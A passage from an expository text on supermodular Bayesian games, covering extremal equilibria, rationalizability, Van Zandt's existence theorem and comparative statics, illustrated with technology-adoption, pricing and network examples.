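This sequence never rises. Since $\sigma^0$ is the greatest strategy profile, $\sigma^1\le\sigma^0$. Each player's greatest best reply weakly increases with the rivals' strategies, so applying $\bar\beta$ to both sides gives $\sigma^2\le\sigma^1$, then $\sigma^3\le\sigma^2$, and so on.

Every profile in the sequence is monotone in type. The profile $\sigma^0$ is monotone because all types of a player take the same action. The later profiles are monotone because, by the lemma of the previous section, the greatest best reply to monotone strategies is monotone.

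For each type $t_i$, the actions $\sigma^0_i(t_i),\sigma^1_i(t_i),\dots$ form a decreasing sequence in a closed and bounded set of vectors, so they converge to an available action, $\bar\sigma_i(t_i)$. A higher type's action is at least as high as a lower type's in every round, and therefore also in the limit.

To see that $\bar\sigma$ is an equilibrium, note that $\sigma_i^{r+1}(t_i)$ is optimal against $\sigma_{-i}^r$. For every action $a_i$, then,

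$$\int u_i\big(\sigma_i^{r+1}(t_i),\sigma_{-i}^r(t_{-i}),t\big)\,dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\;\ge\;\int u_i\big(a_i,\sigma_{-i}^r(t_{-i}),t\big)\,dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i).$$

Payoffs are continuous in actions, so as $r$ grows the payoffs inside both integrals converge for each $t_{-i}$. An integrable function bounds the payoffs, so the integrals also converge by the dominated convergence theorem. The inequality therefore holds in the limit, and $\bar\sigma_i(t_i)$ is a best reply to $\bar\sigma_{-i}$.

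It remains to show that every equilibrium lies below $\bar\sigma$. Let $\sigma^*$ be any equilibrium, monotone or not. It lies below $\sigma^0$. Suppose it lies below $\sigma^r$. Since $\sigma^*_i$ is a best reply to $\sigma^*_{-i}$, it is no higher than the greatest best reply to $\sigma^*_{-i}$, which is no higher than the greatest best reply to $\sigma^r_{-i}$. So $\sigma^*\le\sigma^{r+1}$. By induction, $\sigma^*$ lies below every profile in the sequence, and hence below $\bar\sigma$. This step needs only complementary actions, so the bound also covers non-monotone equilibria.

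Starting every type at its lowest action and repeatedly applying least best replies leads to the least equilibrium. The sequence rises, and each inequality above reverses.

This argument relies on continuity. Consider the increasing function $f(x)=0.25+x/2$ for $x>0.5$ and $f(x)=0.2$ for $x\le0.5$. Applying it repeatedly from $x=1$ gives 0.75, 0.625 and so on down to 0.5, but $f(0.5)=0.2$, so the limit is not a fixed point. Greatest best replies can also jump, but with continuous payoffs they take the upper value at the jump, because a limit of best replies is itself a best reply.

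If the players are interchangeable, both extremal equilibria are symmetric, since the iteration starts from a symmetric profile and updates every player's strategy in the same way. Vives and Vravosinos infer from this that a symmetric supermodular game with only one symmetric equilibrium has no asymmetric equilibria.

### The adoption game

The table gives a firm's gain from adopting, $v_i+q-1.2+k$, against each strategy of its rival, where $q$ is the probability the firm assigns to its rival adopting.

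| Rival's strategy | Type L, $k=0$ | Type H, $k=0$ | Type L, $k=0.3$ | Type H, $k=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Adopt only as H | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Adopt only as L | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Never adopt | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

When $k=0$, the iteration from above starts with everybody adopting. Type L would lose 0.2 by adopting and drops out, while type H gains 0.4 and stays. When the rival adopts only as type H, type H's gain falls to 0.1 but is still positive, so the process stops and "only H adopts" is the greatest equilibrium. The iteration from below starts with nobody adopting and stops immediately because either type would lose by adopting alone, so "nobody adopts" is the least equilibrium.

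At $k=0.3$ both starting points are already equilibria. When everybody adopts, even type L gains 0.1, and when nobody adopts, even type H would lose 0.3 by adopting. By the table's second row, "only H adopts" is also an equilibrium. There are no other pure-strategy equilibria, symmetric or asymmetric. In the greatest equilibrium, where everybody adopts, type L gets 0.1 and type H gets 0.7. When only H adopts, they get 0 and 0.4, and when nobody adopts, both get 0.

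With finitely many types and actions, the iteration ends after finitely many rounds. In a game with two actions, every round except the last switches at least one type from the high action to the low one, and no type ever switches back. Two firms with ten types each have $2^{20}$, or about a million, pure strategy profiles, but at most 20 rounds can change the profile.

### Adoption on a network

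The adoption game is small enough to solve by inspection. Van Zandt illustrates the theorem with a richer game, taken from Sundararajan (2004). Players are connected in a network, and each player values a new technology more when more of their neighbours adopt it. Players know only who their own neighbours are, so a player's type is their set of neighbours. One type is higher than another if it contains all the other's neighbours, and many types are not comparable because neither set contains the other.

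The game satisfies the three conditions. A player gains more from adopting when neighbours adopt, and also when there are more neighbours who might adopt. Even if links form independently, types are correlated, because each additional neighbour of a player also has that player as a neighbour. Beliefs therefore rise with type.

Suppose there are four players and each of the six possible links exists with probability one half. An adopter's payoff is the number of neighbours who adopt minus 1.6. The iteration from above runs as follows.

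| Who adopts | Chance that a given neighbour adopts | Gain with two neighbours | Gain with three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Players with at least two neighbours | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.65 |
| Players with three neighbours | 0.25 | −1.1 | −0.85 |
| Nobody | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

Players with fewer than two neighbours drop out immediately. Adopting is then unprofitable for a player with two neighbours, because each neighbour may have no other link and so not adopt. Once those players have dropped out, even a player linked to everyone expects too few adopters. In the greatest equilibrium, nobody adopts, and since no strategy profile is lower, this is the only equilibrium. If the four players knew that all six links existed, everybody adopting would also be an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1.4 each. With a cost of 1.4 instead of 1.6, the process would have stopped at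 the second row.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the greatest and the least equilibrium. At $k=0.3$ the equilibrium in which only H adopts is monotone, but neither iteration reaches it. Other equilibria between the two may not be monotone, like the one in the previous section where firms adopt only when their type is low.

The theorem also does not predict that players will reach an equilibrium. Suppose that at $k=0.3$ one firm starts by always adopting and the other by never adopting, and that each then best-responds to the other's last strategy. The firms swap strategies every round and never converge, though their play stays between the two extremal equilibria, as it must if it starts there. Convergence is certain if every player's greatest best reply to the starting profile lies at or below the strategy they start with, or if every player's least best reply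 lies at or above it. The proof above uses the most extreme starting points of this kind.

It is unclear which equilibrium the players will coordinate on. At $k=0.3$ everybody prefers the greatest one, which is a reason to expect it, but a type L player would lose 0.9 by adopting alone and would gain only 0.1 if everybody adopted.

### Why the extremes also bound rationalizable play

An equilibrium requires each player to anticipate the others' strategies correctly. Rationalizability requires only that players choose best replies to some belief about the others' play, expect the others to do the same, expect the others to expect it, and so on. For games with private information, the usual version is interim correlated rationalizability, which Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris introduced in 2007. This procedure repeatedly removes, for each type, every action that is not a best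 reply to any conjecture about the rivals' remaining actions. The conjecture must agree with the type's interim belief about the rivals' types, but may otherwise correlate the rivals' actions with one another and with any unknown state in any way.

Yildiz states the result for monotone supermodular games: for each type, every action that survives lies between that type's actions in the least and the greatest equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for games without private information carries over, one type at a time. Let $b$ be the least best reply of type $t_i$ when every rival type takes its lowest action, and let $x$ be an action that is not at or above $b$. Write $\pi(\cdot)$ for the type's expected payoff against those lowest actions. The meet $x\wedge b$ is strictly below $b$, so it cannot be a best reply. With supermodularity this gives

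$$\pi(x\vee b)-\pi(x)\;\ge\;\pi(b)-\pi(x\wedge b)\;>\;0.$$

So raising the action from $x$ to $x\vee b$ is profitable even when the rivals play their lowest actions. Because actions are complementary, it is at least as profitable when the rivals play higher actions, whatever correlation the type induces among those actions. The first round therefore eliminates $x$.

In the second round every rival type plays at least its own $b$, so the same argument applies with the $b$'s as the lowest actions. The resulting lower bounds are the profiles in the iteration from below, which converge to the least equilibrium. The upper bounds come from the iteration from above. No tighter bounds are possible, because equilibrium actions are rationalizable.

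The price game of the previous section shows how quickly elimination can work. Here both firms choose prices between 4 and 8. Each row of the table gives the prices a firm may still charge after a given number of rounds of elimination.

| Round | Firm with cost 2 | Firm with cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 to 8.000 | 4.000 to 8.000 |
| 1 | 5.000 to 6.000 | 6.000 to 7.000 |
| 2 | 5.325 to 5.575 | 6.425 to 6.675 |
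| 3 | 5.414 to 5.476 | 6.524 to 6.586 |
| 4 | 5.437 to 5.452 | 6.548 to 6.563 |

A firm adjusts its price by a quarter of any change in the price it expects from its rival, so each interval is a quarter as wide as the one before. The two sequences converge to the same prices, 5.44 and 6.56, which are the only equilibrium prices and also the only rationalizable ones.

In the adoption game with $k=0$, elimination determines type L's action but not type H's. Type L stays out because it would lose at least 0.2 by adopting, whatever its rival did. Type H adopts if it believes its rival will adopt with probability above 0.6. That belief is reasonable if it expects other H types to adopt, because it assigns probability 0.7 to facing one. But it can also reasonably expect its rival to stay out, and then it stays out too.

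Kunimoto and Yamashita's order on types relies on this connection between extremal equilibria and rationalizability. A type's rationalizable actions depend only on its beliefs about the unknown state, its beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. The same must therefore be true of its actions in the two extremal equilibria. Other equilibria can depend on irrelevant details. Suppose that at $k=0.3$ both firms see the same coin toss before they choose. It is then an equilibrium for both to adopt after heads and neither after tails, even though the coin doesn't affect payoffs. In the extremal equilibria both firms ignore it.

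The coin toss is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on signals that may be correlated with one another. Milgrom and Roberts found that in games without private information, the greatest and the least equilibrium also bound the correlated equilibria.

### Why Tarski's theorem is not enough

Because best replies rise with the rivals' strategies, applying Tarski's theorem directly to strategies might be simpler than iterating, but whether this is possible depends on how a strategy is defined.

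In the ex ante formulation, players maximise expected payoffs under a shared prior before learning their types, so two strategies can be treated as the same if they differ only on a set of types with probability zero. Vives used this formulation in his 1990 existence theorem. If actions are vectors, the strategies form a complete lattice and Tarski's theorem applies. However, a set of types with probability zero may not choose best replies.

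The interim formulation takes each type's beliefs as given, whether or not they come from a prior, and requires every type to play a best reply. Van Zandt cites a remark by Roger Myerson in its favour. A type represents what a player already knows when the game begins, so a payoff computed before the player has that knowledge is irrelevant to any decision. For example, if a player's type includes gender, the ex ante approach requires the player to plan both for being male and for being female, maximising an average of the two payoffs.

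Strategies in this formulation do not form a complete lattice when there is a continuum of types. For example, suppose a player's types are the numbers between 0 and 1, the player has two actions, and $G$ is a set of types that is not measurable. For each $t$ in $G$, consider the strategy "take the high action only if the type is exactly $t$". Each of these strategies is measurable, but they have no least upper bound among measurable strategies. Any upper bound must take the high action everywhere on $G$. Since $G$ is not measurable, a measurable upper bound must also take the high action at some type outside $G$. Lowering the action at that one type gives a smaller upper bound that is still measurable, so no measurable upper bound is the least.

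The ex ante formulation avoids this problem if single types have probability zero, because it then treats each strategy in the example as the same as "always take the low action". Without a common prior, there is no agreed set of types that can be ignored. One type of a rival may be certain that this player's type is exactly 0.3, so the action at 0.3 matters to that rival however unlikely others think that type is.

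Requiring strategies to be measurable can rule out equilibrium in games without complementarity. There are two-player games with finitely many actions in which some type can gain more than a fixed positive amount by deviating, whatever measurable strategies the players use.

### Van Zandt's existence theorem

Van Zandt's 2010 theorem, which grew out of his work with Vives, covers the interim formulation in full. It places no restriction on the sets of types, so they need not be ordered. Payoffs must be bounded, measurable in types and continuous in actions, and satisfy the condition of complementary actions. Each action set must be a compact metric lattice, a class that includes the closed and bounded sets of vectors used so far. The probability that a type assigns to any event must vary measurably with the type. Under these conditions, the game has a greatest and a least equilibrium in pure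 strategies, in which every type chooses a best reply.

Instead of Tarski's theorem, he uses a fixed-point theorem that involves only sequences. Let $X$ be a partially ordered set with a greatest element, in which every decreasing sequence has a greatest lower bound, called its limit. Let $f:X\to X$ be increasing, and suppose that whenever a sequence $x^r$ decreases to $x$, the sequence $f(x^r)$ decreases to $f(x)$. Then $f$ has a greatest fixed point, which is the limit of the sequence obtained by applying $f$ repeatedly to the greatest element of $X$. The proof is the same as the one given above for $\bar\beta$, but without reference to the game. Measurable strategies meet the requirement on $X$ because the limit of a sequence of measurable functions is measurable. Measurability can fail only for suprema and infima over uncountable sets, which the iteration does not use.

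The harder part is to show that the greatest best reply is a measurable strategy. If types are numbers, a monotone reply is automatically measurable. In two dimensions, a monotone function may not be. Consider a function that is 0 below the line $t_1+t_2=1$ and 1 above it. No two points on the line are comparable, so the function is monotone whatever values between 0 and 1 it takes there, and one can choose those values so that it is not Borel measurable. If types have no order, monotonicity cannot be used to prove measurability.

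Van Zandt proceeds in four steps, with the rivals' strategies held fixed:

1. The player's expected payoff is continuous and supermodular in the player's own action and measurable in the player's own type.
2. For each type, the set of best replies is nonempty and compact, and the set varies measurably with the type.
3. A theorem of Castaing and Valadier then provides a countable list of measurable strategies $s_1,s_2,\dots$ that are all best replies and whose actions at each type come arbitrarily close to every best reply of that type.
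4. Let $m_1=s_1$ and $m_r=m_{r-1}\vee s_r$. Joins of best replies are best replies, because payoffs are supermodular, and joining two measurable strategies gives a measurable strategy. The sequence $m_r$ rises to a limit that is a best reply and lies above all the others.

The limit is the greatest best reply, and it is measurable because it took only countably many steps to build.

The theorem covers the game of the previous section in which beliefs fell with type and the second firm adopted only as type L. Starting from everybody adopting, the first firm's type L drops out in round one. In round two the second firm's type H drops out because it expects to face a type L, while its type L stays in because it expects to face a type H. The second firm's strategy is therefore monotone until round two. The iteration from below ends at the same profile. When types have an order and satisfy the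 other two conditions of a monotone supermodular game, the iteration starts with monotone strategies and every later round also gives monotone strategies, which yields the theorem of Van Zandt and Vives again.

### A continuum of players

Models of bank runs and currency attacks often have so many players that no single one affects the outcome. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such games. It describes the population by a distribution of characteristics instead of listing individual players. A player's payoff depends on their own characteristic and action, an unknown state of nature, and the distribution of actions across the population. Beliefs are as general as in Van Zandt's theorem. The model requires no common prior and no order on beliefs, and two players with the same characteristic may hold different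 beliefs.

Distributions of actions may not form a lattice, even if actions do. Take the two distributions from the previous section, now over pairs of binary actions: one puts probability one half on $(0,0)$ and on $(1,1)$; the other puts one half on $(1,0)$ and on $(0,1)$. Under first-order stochastic dominance, they have upper bounds but no least upper bound. Balbus and colleagues therefore work with strategies, which assign an action to each combination of characteristic and belief, and use rationalizability to find equilibria. They eliminate actions round by round and use one of Van Zandt's lemmas to show that the greatest surviving action in every round is a measurable function of characteristic and belief. They then prove that everyone playing their greatest rationalizable action is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and likewise for the least. It follows that the game has exactly one equilibrium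 if and only if every player, whatever they believe, has exactly one rationalizable action.

This was also the first proof that equilibria exist in games with a continuum of both players and states of nature. One can add large players, such as a government or a central bank, but the notation becomes heavier. The model is static, and the authors expect that extending it to dynamic games would be difficult, partly because one could no longer ignore events of probability zero.

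One application of the theory is a large version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game. Each player in a population chooses whether to attack a risky target or a safe one. Let $\vartheta$ be the share of players who choose the risky target. In the good state the risky target pays $M\vartheta-L(1-\vartheta)$ and the safe one pays 0, with $L>M>0$, so the risky target is worthwhile only if more than half the population chooses it. In the bad state the safe target is at least as good whatever the others do. The players are spread evenly round a circle. If the state is good, a signal starts at one point and travels round the circle, possibly for many laps, until it stops at a random moment. Each player knows only how many times the signal has passed them.

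Everybody choosing the risky target regardless of signals is the greatest equilibrium, and everybody choosing the safe one is the least. There is no equilibrium in between in which players choose the safe target if they have seen no signal and the risky one if they have seen enough. In such an equilibrium, there would be an earliest point in the signal's journey at which the players it reaches choose the risky target. A player reached at that point knows that the signal died within the next lap, and that only players reached later can join the attack. If the signal lasts one lap on average, the player expects them to be about 42% of the population. The expected share is below one half for any average lifetime, so the player prefers the safe target. Therefore, in any equilibrium where uninformed players choose the safe target, even players who have seen the signal pass a hundred times choose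 it, although they know that the state is good and that everyone else knows it.

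## How equilibria respond to changes in payoffs and beliefs

The iteration that finds the greatest equilibrium can also be used to show how that equilibrium moves when the game changes. Suppose a change raises the players' greatest best replies. The iteration for the new game starts from the same highest strategies as before and stays at or above the old iteration in every round, so it ends at an equilibrium at least as high. The same reasoning applies to the least equilibrium, with the iteration starting from the lowest strategies. Milgrom and Roberts proved such a result for parameters that enter payoffs, in games without private information. Van Zandt and Vives proved one for changes in beliefs.

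### A change in payoffs

Let the payoffs $u_i(a,t;\theta)$ depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as a subsidy or the strength of demand. Suppose actions are complementary at every value of $\theta$, and each $u_i$ has increasing differences in the player's own action $a_i$ and $\theta$. Then every type's action rises with $\theta$ in both the greatest and the least equilibrium.

For the proof, take $\theta'\ge\theta$ and hold the rivals' strategies fixed. For every $t_{-i}$, the gain from a higher action is at least as large at $\theta'$ as at $\theta$, so the average gain is too. By Topkis's theorem, the greatest best replies satisfy $\bar\beta^{\theta'}(\sigma)\ge\bar\beta^{\theta}(\sigma)$ for every strategy profile $\sigma$. Now let $\sigma^r$ be the iteration from above at $\theta$, and $\rho^r$ the one at $\theta'$. They start at the same profile, and if $\rho^r\ge\sigma^r$ then

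$$\rho^{r+1}=\bar\beta^{\theta'}(\rho^r)\;\ge\;\bar\beta^{\theta'}(\sigma^r)\;\ge\;\bar\beta^{\theta}(\sigma^r)=\sigma^{r+1}.$$

The first inequality holds because best replies rise with the rivals' strategies, and the second because best replies rise with the parameter. The order between the two iterations therefore holds in every round and in the limit. The argument requires no order on types and no condition on beliefs.

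In the adoption game, the subsidy $k$ raises the gain from adopting one for one. The two extremal equilibria respond as follows.

| Subsidy $k$ | Who adopts in the least equilibrium | Who adopts in the greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0 | Nobody | Only H |
| 0.3 | Nobody | Everybody |
| 0.7 | Only H | Everybody |
| 1 | Everybody | Everybody |

The greatest equilibrium changes at $k=-0.1$, where type H breaks even when other H types adopt, and at $k=0.2$, where type L breaks even when everybody adopts. The least equilibrium changes at $k=0.6$, where type H breaks even when nobody else adopts, and at $k=0.9$, where type L breaks even when only H types adopt. A subsidy of 0.3 is therefore enough to make universal adoption possible, but it is certain only if the subsidy exceeds 0.9.

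The theorem also applies if the parameter enters only one player's payoff. Suppose the first firm gets a subsidy of 1 and the second gets none. In the iteration from below, the first firm's type H adopts first, since it gains 0.4 even if the second firm does not adopt. The second firm's type H then gains $0.6+0.7-1.2=0.1$ from adopting, so it adopts without a subsidy. The first firm's type L then adopts too, since it gains $0.3-0.2=0.1$. The iteration from above ends at the same strategies, so this is the only equilibrium.

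### A change in beliefs

Suppose the interim beliefs in a monotone supermodular game change from $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$ to $p_i'(\cdot\mid t_i)$. If $p_i'(\cdot\mid t_i)$ first-order stochastically dominates $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$ for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$, then the greatest and least equilibria both rise. This dominance compares the same type's beliefs before and after the change, whereas the condition of rising beliefs compares the beliefs of different types in one game.

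The proof differs from the previous one only in why best replies rise. They now rise because beliefs change, by the earlier lemma, which requires the rivals' strategies to be monotone. The iteration in the old game uses only monotone strategies $\sigma^r$, so $\bar\beta'(\sigma^r)\ge\bar\beta(\sigma^r)$ in every round, where $\bar\beta'$ is the greatest best reply under the new beliefs. The chain of inequalities then holds as before. Beliefs need to rise with type in only one of the two games.

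The greatest equilibrium shifts down if $k$ stays at 0 and type H's probability of facing another H falls from 0.7 to 0.5, while type L's stays at 0.3. These beliefs follow from a common prior with probability 3/16 on two high types, 3/16 on each mixed pair and 7/16 on two low types. Starting from everybody adopting, type L drops out as before. Type H's gain is then $0.6+0.5-1.2=-0.1$, down from 0.1, so type H drops out too. The greatest equilibrium falls from "only H adopts" to "nobody adopts", although no firm's costs or values have changed.

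The theorem concerns interim beliefs, and a more favourable prior does not always make these more favourable. For example, suppose $k=-0.05$ and we replace the original prior with one in which each firm is H with probability 0.6, independently of the other. The new prior dominates the old one: both firms are high with probability 0.36 instead of 0.35, and at least one is high with probability 0.84 instead of 0.65. But a type H firm now assigns probability 0.6 instead of 0.7 to its rival being high. Its gain when only H types adopt falls from 0.05 to $-0.05$, and in the greatest equilibrium nobody adopts, again. In the original game, a firm's being high was evidence that its rival was high, but under independence it is not. More precise signals, by contrast, tend to raise the beliefs of high types and lower those of low types.

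In the price game, a change in one type's beliefs changes both types' equilibrium prices. Suppose a low-cost firm raises the probability it assigns to facing a high-cost rival from 0.3 to 0.5, while a high-cost firm's beliefs stay the same. The low-cost firm's equilibrium price rises from 5.44 to 5.51. The high-cost firm's price also rises, by about 0.006, because it may be facing a low-cost rival that now charges more.

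### How large the response is

Neither theorem says how far equilibrium actions move. When payoffs are smooth, Vives obtains the size from a symmetric game in which each player's best reply $r(\tilde a,\theta)$ depends on the average action $\tilde a$. An equilibrium satisfies $a=r(a,\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{da}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}+r'\,\frac{da}{d\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{da}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial r/\partial\theta}{1-r'},$$

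where $r'$ is the slope of the best reply in the average action. The numerator is the direct effect, meaning what a player would do if the others stood still. With $0<r'<1$, dividing by $1-r'$ amplifies it. One can read $1/(1-r')=1+r'+r'^2+\cdots$ as rounds of adjustment: players respond to the parameter, then to one another's responses, and so on.

In the price game, $r'$ is 0.25. If the constant in demand rises from 12 to 13, the direct effect on each price is 0.25, and the full effect is $0.25/(1-0.25)=1/3$. The prices rise from 5.44 to 5.78 and from 6.56 to 6.89.

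If a change affects types differently, the multiplier becomes a matrix that depends on beliefs. Write $d$ for the list of direct effects on the types and $\Delta$ for the list of full effects. Then $\Delta=d+B\Delta$, where each entry of $B$ is the slope of the best reply times the probability that the row's type assigns to the column's type. The solution is

$$\Delta=(I-B)^{-1}d=d+Bd+B^2d+\cdots$$

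Suppose the higher of the two possible costs rises from 4 to 5. The direct effect raises the high-cost firm's price by 0.5 and leaves the low-cost firm's unchanged. With the original beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, the high-cost firm's equilibrium price rises by 0.61 and the low-cost firm's by 0.06. The more strongly costs are correlated, the less the low-cost firm's price rises.

An extremal equilibrium may also not move. In the adoption game, any increase in the subsidy between 0.3 and 0.6 leaves both extremes unchanged. A strict increase follows if actions are numbers that can vary continuously, payoffs are differentiable, and a higher parameter strictly raises the marginal payoff to a player's own action. If a type's equilibrium action is neither the lowest nor the highest available, its expected marginal payoff at that action is zero. After the parameter rises, rivals act at least as high as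 before, so the marginal payoff at the old action is now positive and that action is no longer optimal. By the theorem, the action cannot have fallen, so it must have risen.

### Equilibria between the extremes

The multiplier formula gives a negative effect when the slope of the best reply exceeds one. In the search game, traders' best reply is $\theta g(\bar a)$ with $g(a)=3a^2-2a^3$. At $\theta=0.9$, its slope is 0.75 at the greatest equilibrium, $5/6$, but 1.2 at the middle equilibrium, $2/3$. The direct effect of $\theta$ at the middle equilibrium is 0.74, so the total effect is $0.74/(1-1.2)=-3.7$, and search there falls as a match becomes more valuable.

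The best-reply curve crosses the diagonal from below at that point, and raising the curve moves such a crossing to the left. Raising the curve cannot move the two outer equilibria to the left, because there it crosses or touches the diagonal from above. If the slope is below one everywhere, the curve can cross the diagonal only once, which is the basis for the uniqueness results in global games.

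When $\theta$ rises from 0.9 to 1, the middle equilibrium falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$, but traders who start at $2/3$ would move up. If they best-respond each round to the previous round's effort, their effort rises from 0.67 to 0.74, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.98, and continues towards 1.

Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, proved that this is general in games with strategic complementarities. An increase in the parameter sets off an upward adjustment from any equilibrium, for a broad class of learning processes. For best replies the proof is short. Let $a^0$ be an equilibrium at $\theta$, and let the players use their greatest best replies at $\theta'\ge\theta$. The first round gives

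$$a^1=\bar\beta^{\theta'}(a^0)\;\ge\;\bar\beta^{\theta}(a^0)\;\ge\;a^0.$$

Since best replies are increasing, $a^2\ge a^1$, and the sequence keeps rising. If payoffs are continuous, its limit is an equilibrium at $\theta'$ and lies at or above $a^0$.

His second result is that an equilibrium $a^*(\theta)$ that falls continuously as $\theta$ rises is unstable, meaning that play can start arbitrarily close to it and fail to return. At $\theta'$ slightly above $\theta$, the equilibrium $a^*(\theta')$ is slightly below $a^*(\theta)$. If the players at $\theta'$ start from $a^*(\theta)$, their actions never go below it, so they cannot converge to $a^*(\theta')$, however close it is.

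In 1947, Paul Samuelson proposed the correspondence principle, the idea that economists can use an equilibrium's stability to work out which way it moves when a parameter changes. His version applied to smooth models in one dimension, while Echenique's covers many dimensions. Under some further conditions, an equilibrium rises with the parameter exactly when it is stable. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, proved weaker results of the same kind, including that some selections of equilibria that fail to rise with the parameter must pick out unstable ones.

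Upward adjustment gives temporary policies lasting effects. Suppose nobody adopts when the subsidy is $k=0.3$, and the government raises it to 1. Type H adopts, and then so does type L. If the subsidy later returns to 0.3, everybody continues to adopt, because type L still gains 0.1. If it drops to 0, type L stops adopting but type H continues.

The argument about payoffs works from any equilibrium, monotone or not, but the argument about beliefs requires a monotone starting point. In the earlier game with gains $a_j-0.5$ for type L and $a_j-0.4$ for type H, adopting only as L is an equilibrium. Suppose type L's probability of a high rival rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while type H's stays at 0.7. Because high types stay out, type L now expects its rival to adopt with probability 0.4. It would lose 0.1 by adopting, so it stops. The upward shift in beliefs has therefore lowered play from this equilibrium,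 while the greatest and least equilibria, where everybody and nobody adopts respectively, have not moved.

Studying how players adjust can also give an answer when comparing equilibria does not. Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Monotone Comparative Statics*, consider a joint venture where two partners choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$. They share the output, $2\min\{a_1,a_2\}$, equally, and effort costs each of them less than its product. Any pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and none is stable. If the first partner becomes more productive, output is $2\min\{ta_1,a_2\}$ with $t>1$, and the equilibria are all the pairs with $a_2=ta_1$. Output is higher than before in some of these equilibria and lower in others. The payoff theorem does not apply either, because the first partner's best reply, $a_2/t$, falls as $t$ rises.

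Balbus and colleagues allow any process in which each player's next effort lies between their best replies to the lowest and to the highest efforts of recent rounds. If both efforts are 0.5 when $t$ rises to 1.25, then in the long run the first partner's effort lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second's between 0.5 and 0.625. If the partners settle on a new equilibrium, output is between 1 and 1.25, so it cannot end up below its original level of 1.

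### Who gains

Suppose the game has positive externalities, meaning that each player's payoff does not fall when the others raise their actions. Then the greatest equilibrium is the best one for every type, just as it is for every player when there is no private information. Rivals' actions are at least as high in the greatest equilibrium as in any other, so a type that kept its action from the other equilibrium would do at least as well as it did there, and its best reply does at least as well as that. Likewise, the least equilibrium is the worst for every type. With negative externalities, as in an arms race, the ranking reverses.

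When an increase in a parameter raises the greatest equilibrium, every type gains from the higher actions of the others. But every type is sure to be better off overall only if the increase does not lower payoffs directly. A subsidy to adopters does not lower them (leaving aside who pays for it), but a fine on non-adopters does. In the adoption game with $k=0$, a fine of 0.3 changes the gain from adopting by the same amount as a subsidy of 0.3, so it produces the same equilibria. The greatest equilibrium goes from "only H adopts" to "everybody adopts". Type H's payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but type L's falls from 0 to $-0.2$. In the least equilibrium, nobody adopts and everybody pays the fine.

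For an upward shift in beliefs, the corresponding extra condition is that a player's payoff does not fall as the other players' types rise, holding all actions fixed. When strategies are monotone, the payoff is then increasing in the other players' types. A type with a more favourable belief therefore expects a higher payoff from any action, and the rise in the other players' strategies increases it further.

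### A denser network

Van Zandt applies the belief theorem to the network game, where a player's type is their set of neighbours. The theorem requires that a player with more neighbours expects the other players to have more neighbours. He states this as a condition on any list of neighbour sets, one for each other player. The probability that every other player has at least the neighbours listed for them must not fall when the player's own set grows. Stochastic dominance requires somewhat more, because it also covers events such as "at least one of these players has many neighbours".

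Both requirements hold if links form independently. To see why, we can compare a player with neighbour set $G$ to the same player with a larger set $G'$. The links among the other players do not depend on this player's links, so we can use the same random draw of them in both cases. Every other player's neighbour set under $G'$ is then either the same as under $G$ or the same plus this player. For every draw, an increasing function of these sets is at least as high under $G'$ as under $G$, so its expected value is too.

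A random network does not qualify if everybody knows that it is a star, with one player linked to all the others and no other links, but not who is at the centre. A player with one neighbour knows that this neighbour is linked to everyone, and the player at the centre knows that each neighbour has no other link. A player with more neighbours therefore expects the others to have fewer.

Suppose each possible link in the network exists with probability $\pi$, so that raising $\pi$ makes the network denser. Given a player's own neighbours, the only uncertainty is about links among the other players. We can represent this uncertainty by assigning each of those links a random number between 0 and 1 and counting the link as present if its number is below $\pi$. Raising $\pi$ then adds links and removes none, so every type's belief shifts up. By the theorem, the greatest and least equilibria rise.

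In the earlier example, with four players, an adoption cost of 1.6 and $\pi=0.5$, nobody adopted. A neighbour is certain to have one link and has at least one more with probability $1-(1-\pi)^2$. Players with two neighbours are willing to adopt if this probability is at least 0.8, which requires $\pi$ of at least 0.553. The greatest equilibrium then looks like this:

| Chance of each link | Who adopts | Chance that a given neighbour adopts | Payoff with two neighbours | Payoff with three neighbours | Expected share of adopters |
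|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | Two or more neighbours | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 65% |
| 0.75 | Two or more neighbours | 0.94 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 84% |
| 0.9 | Two or more neighbours | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 97% |

Increasing $\pi$ from 0.55 to 0.56 raises expected adoption from zero to 59%. Beyond that point no type changes its action, and adoption grows only because more players have at least two neighbours. Each type's payoff still increases, since its neighbours become more likely to adopt. In the least equilibrium, nobody adopts at any $\pi$, because adopting alone always loses 1.6.

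In this example, a player needs to know only one thing about an equilibrium, the probability that a neighbour adopts. *Local network effects and complex network structure* (Sundararajan, 2007) ranks equilibria by this probability in a more general model where players also differ in how much they value the product. It shows that all symmetric equilibria are monotone and that everyone prefers those with a higher adoption probability. Only the greatest is coalition-proof, meaning that no group of players can gain from a joint change of plan that its own members would stick to.

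At $\pi=0.75$, for instance, the four-player game has a third equilibrium, in which only players with three neighbours adopt. In this equilibrium, a neighbour adopts with probability 0.56 and an adopter's payoff is 0.09, compared with 1.21 for the same player in the greatest equilibrium.

### Which types are higher in every game

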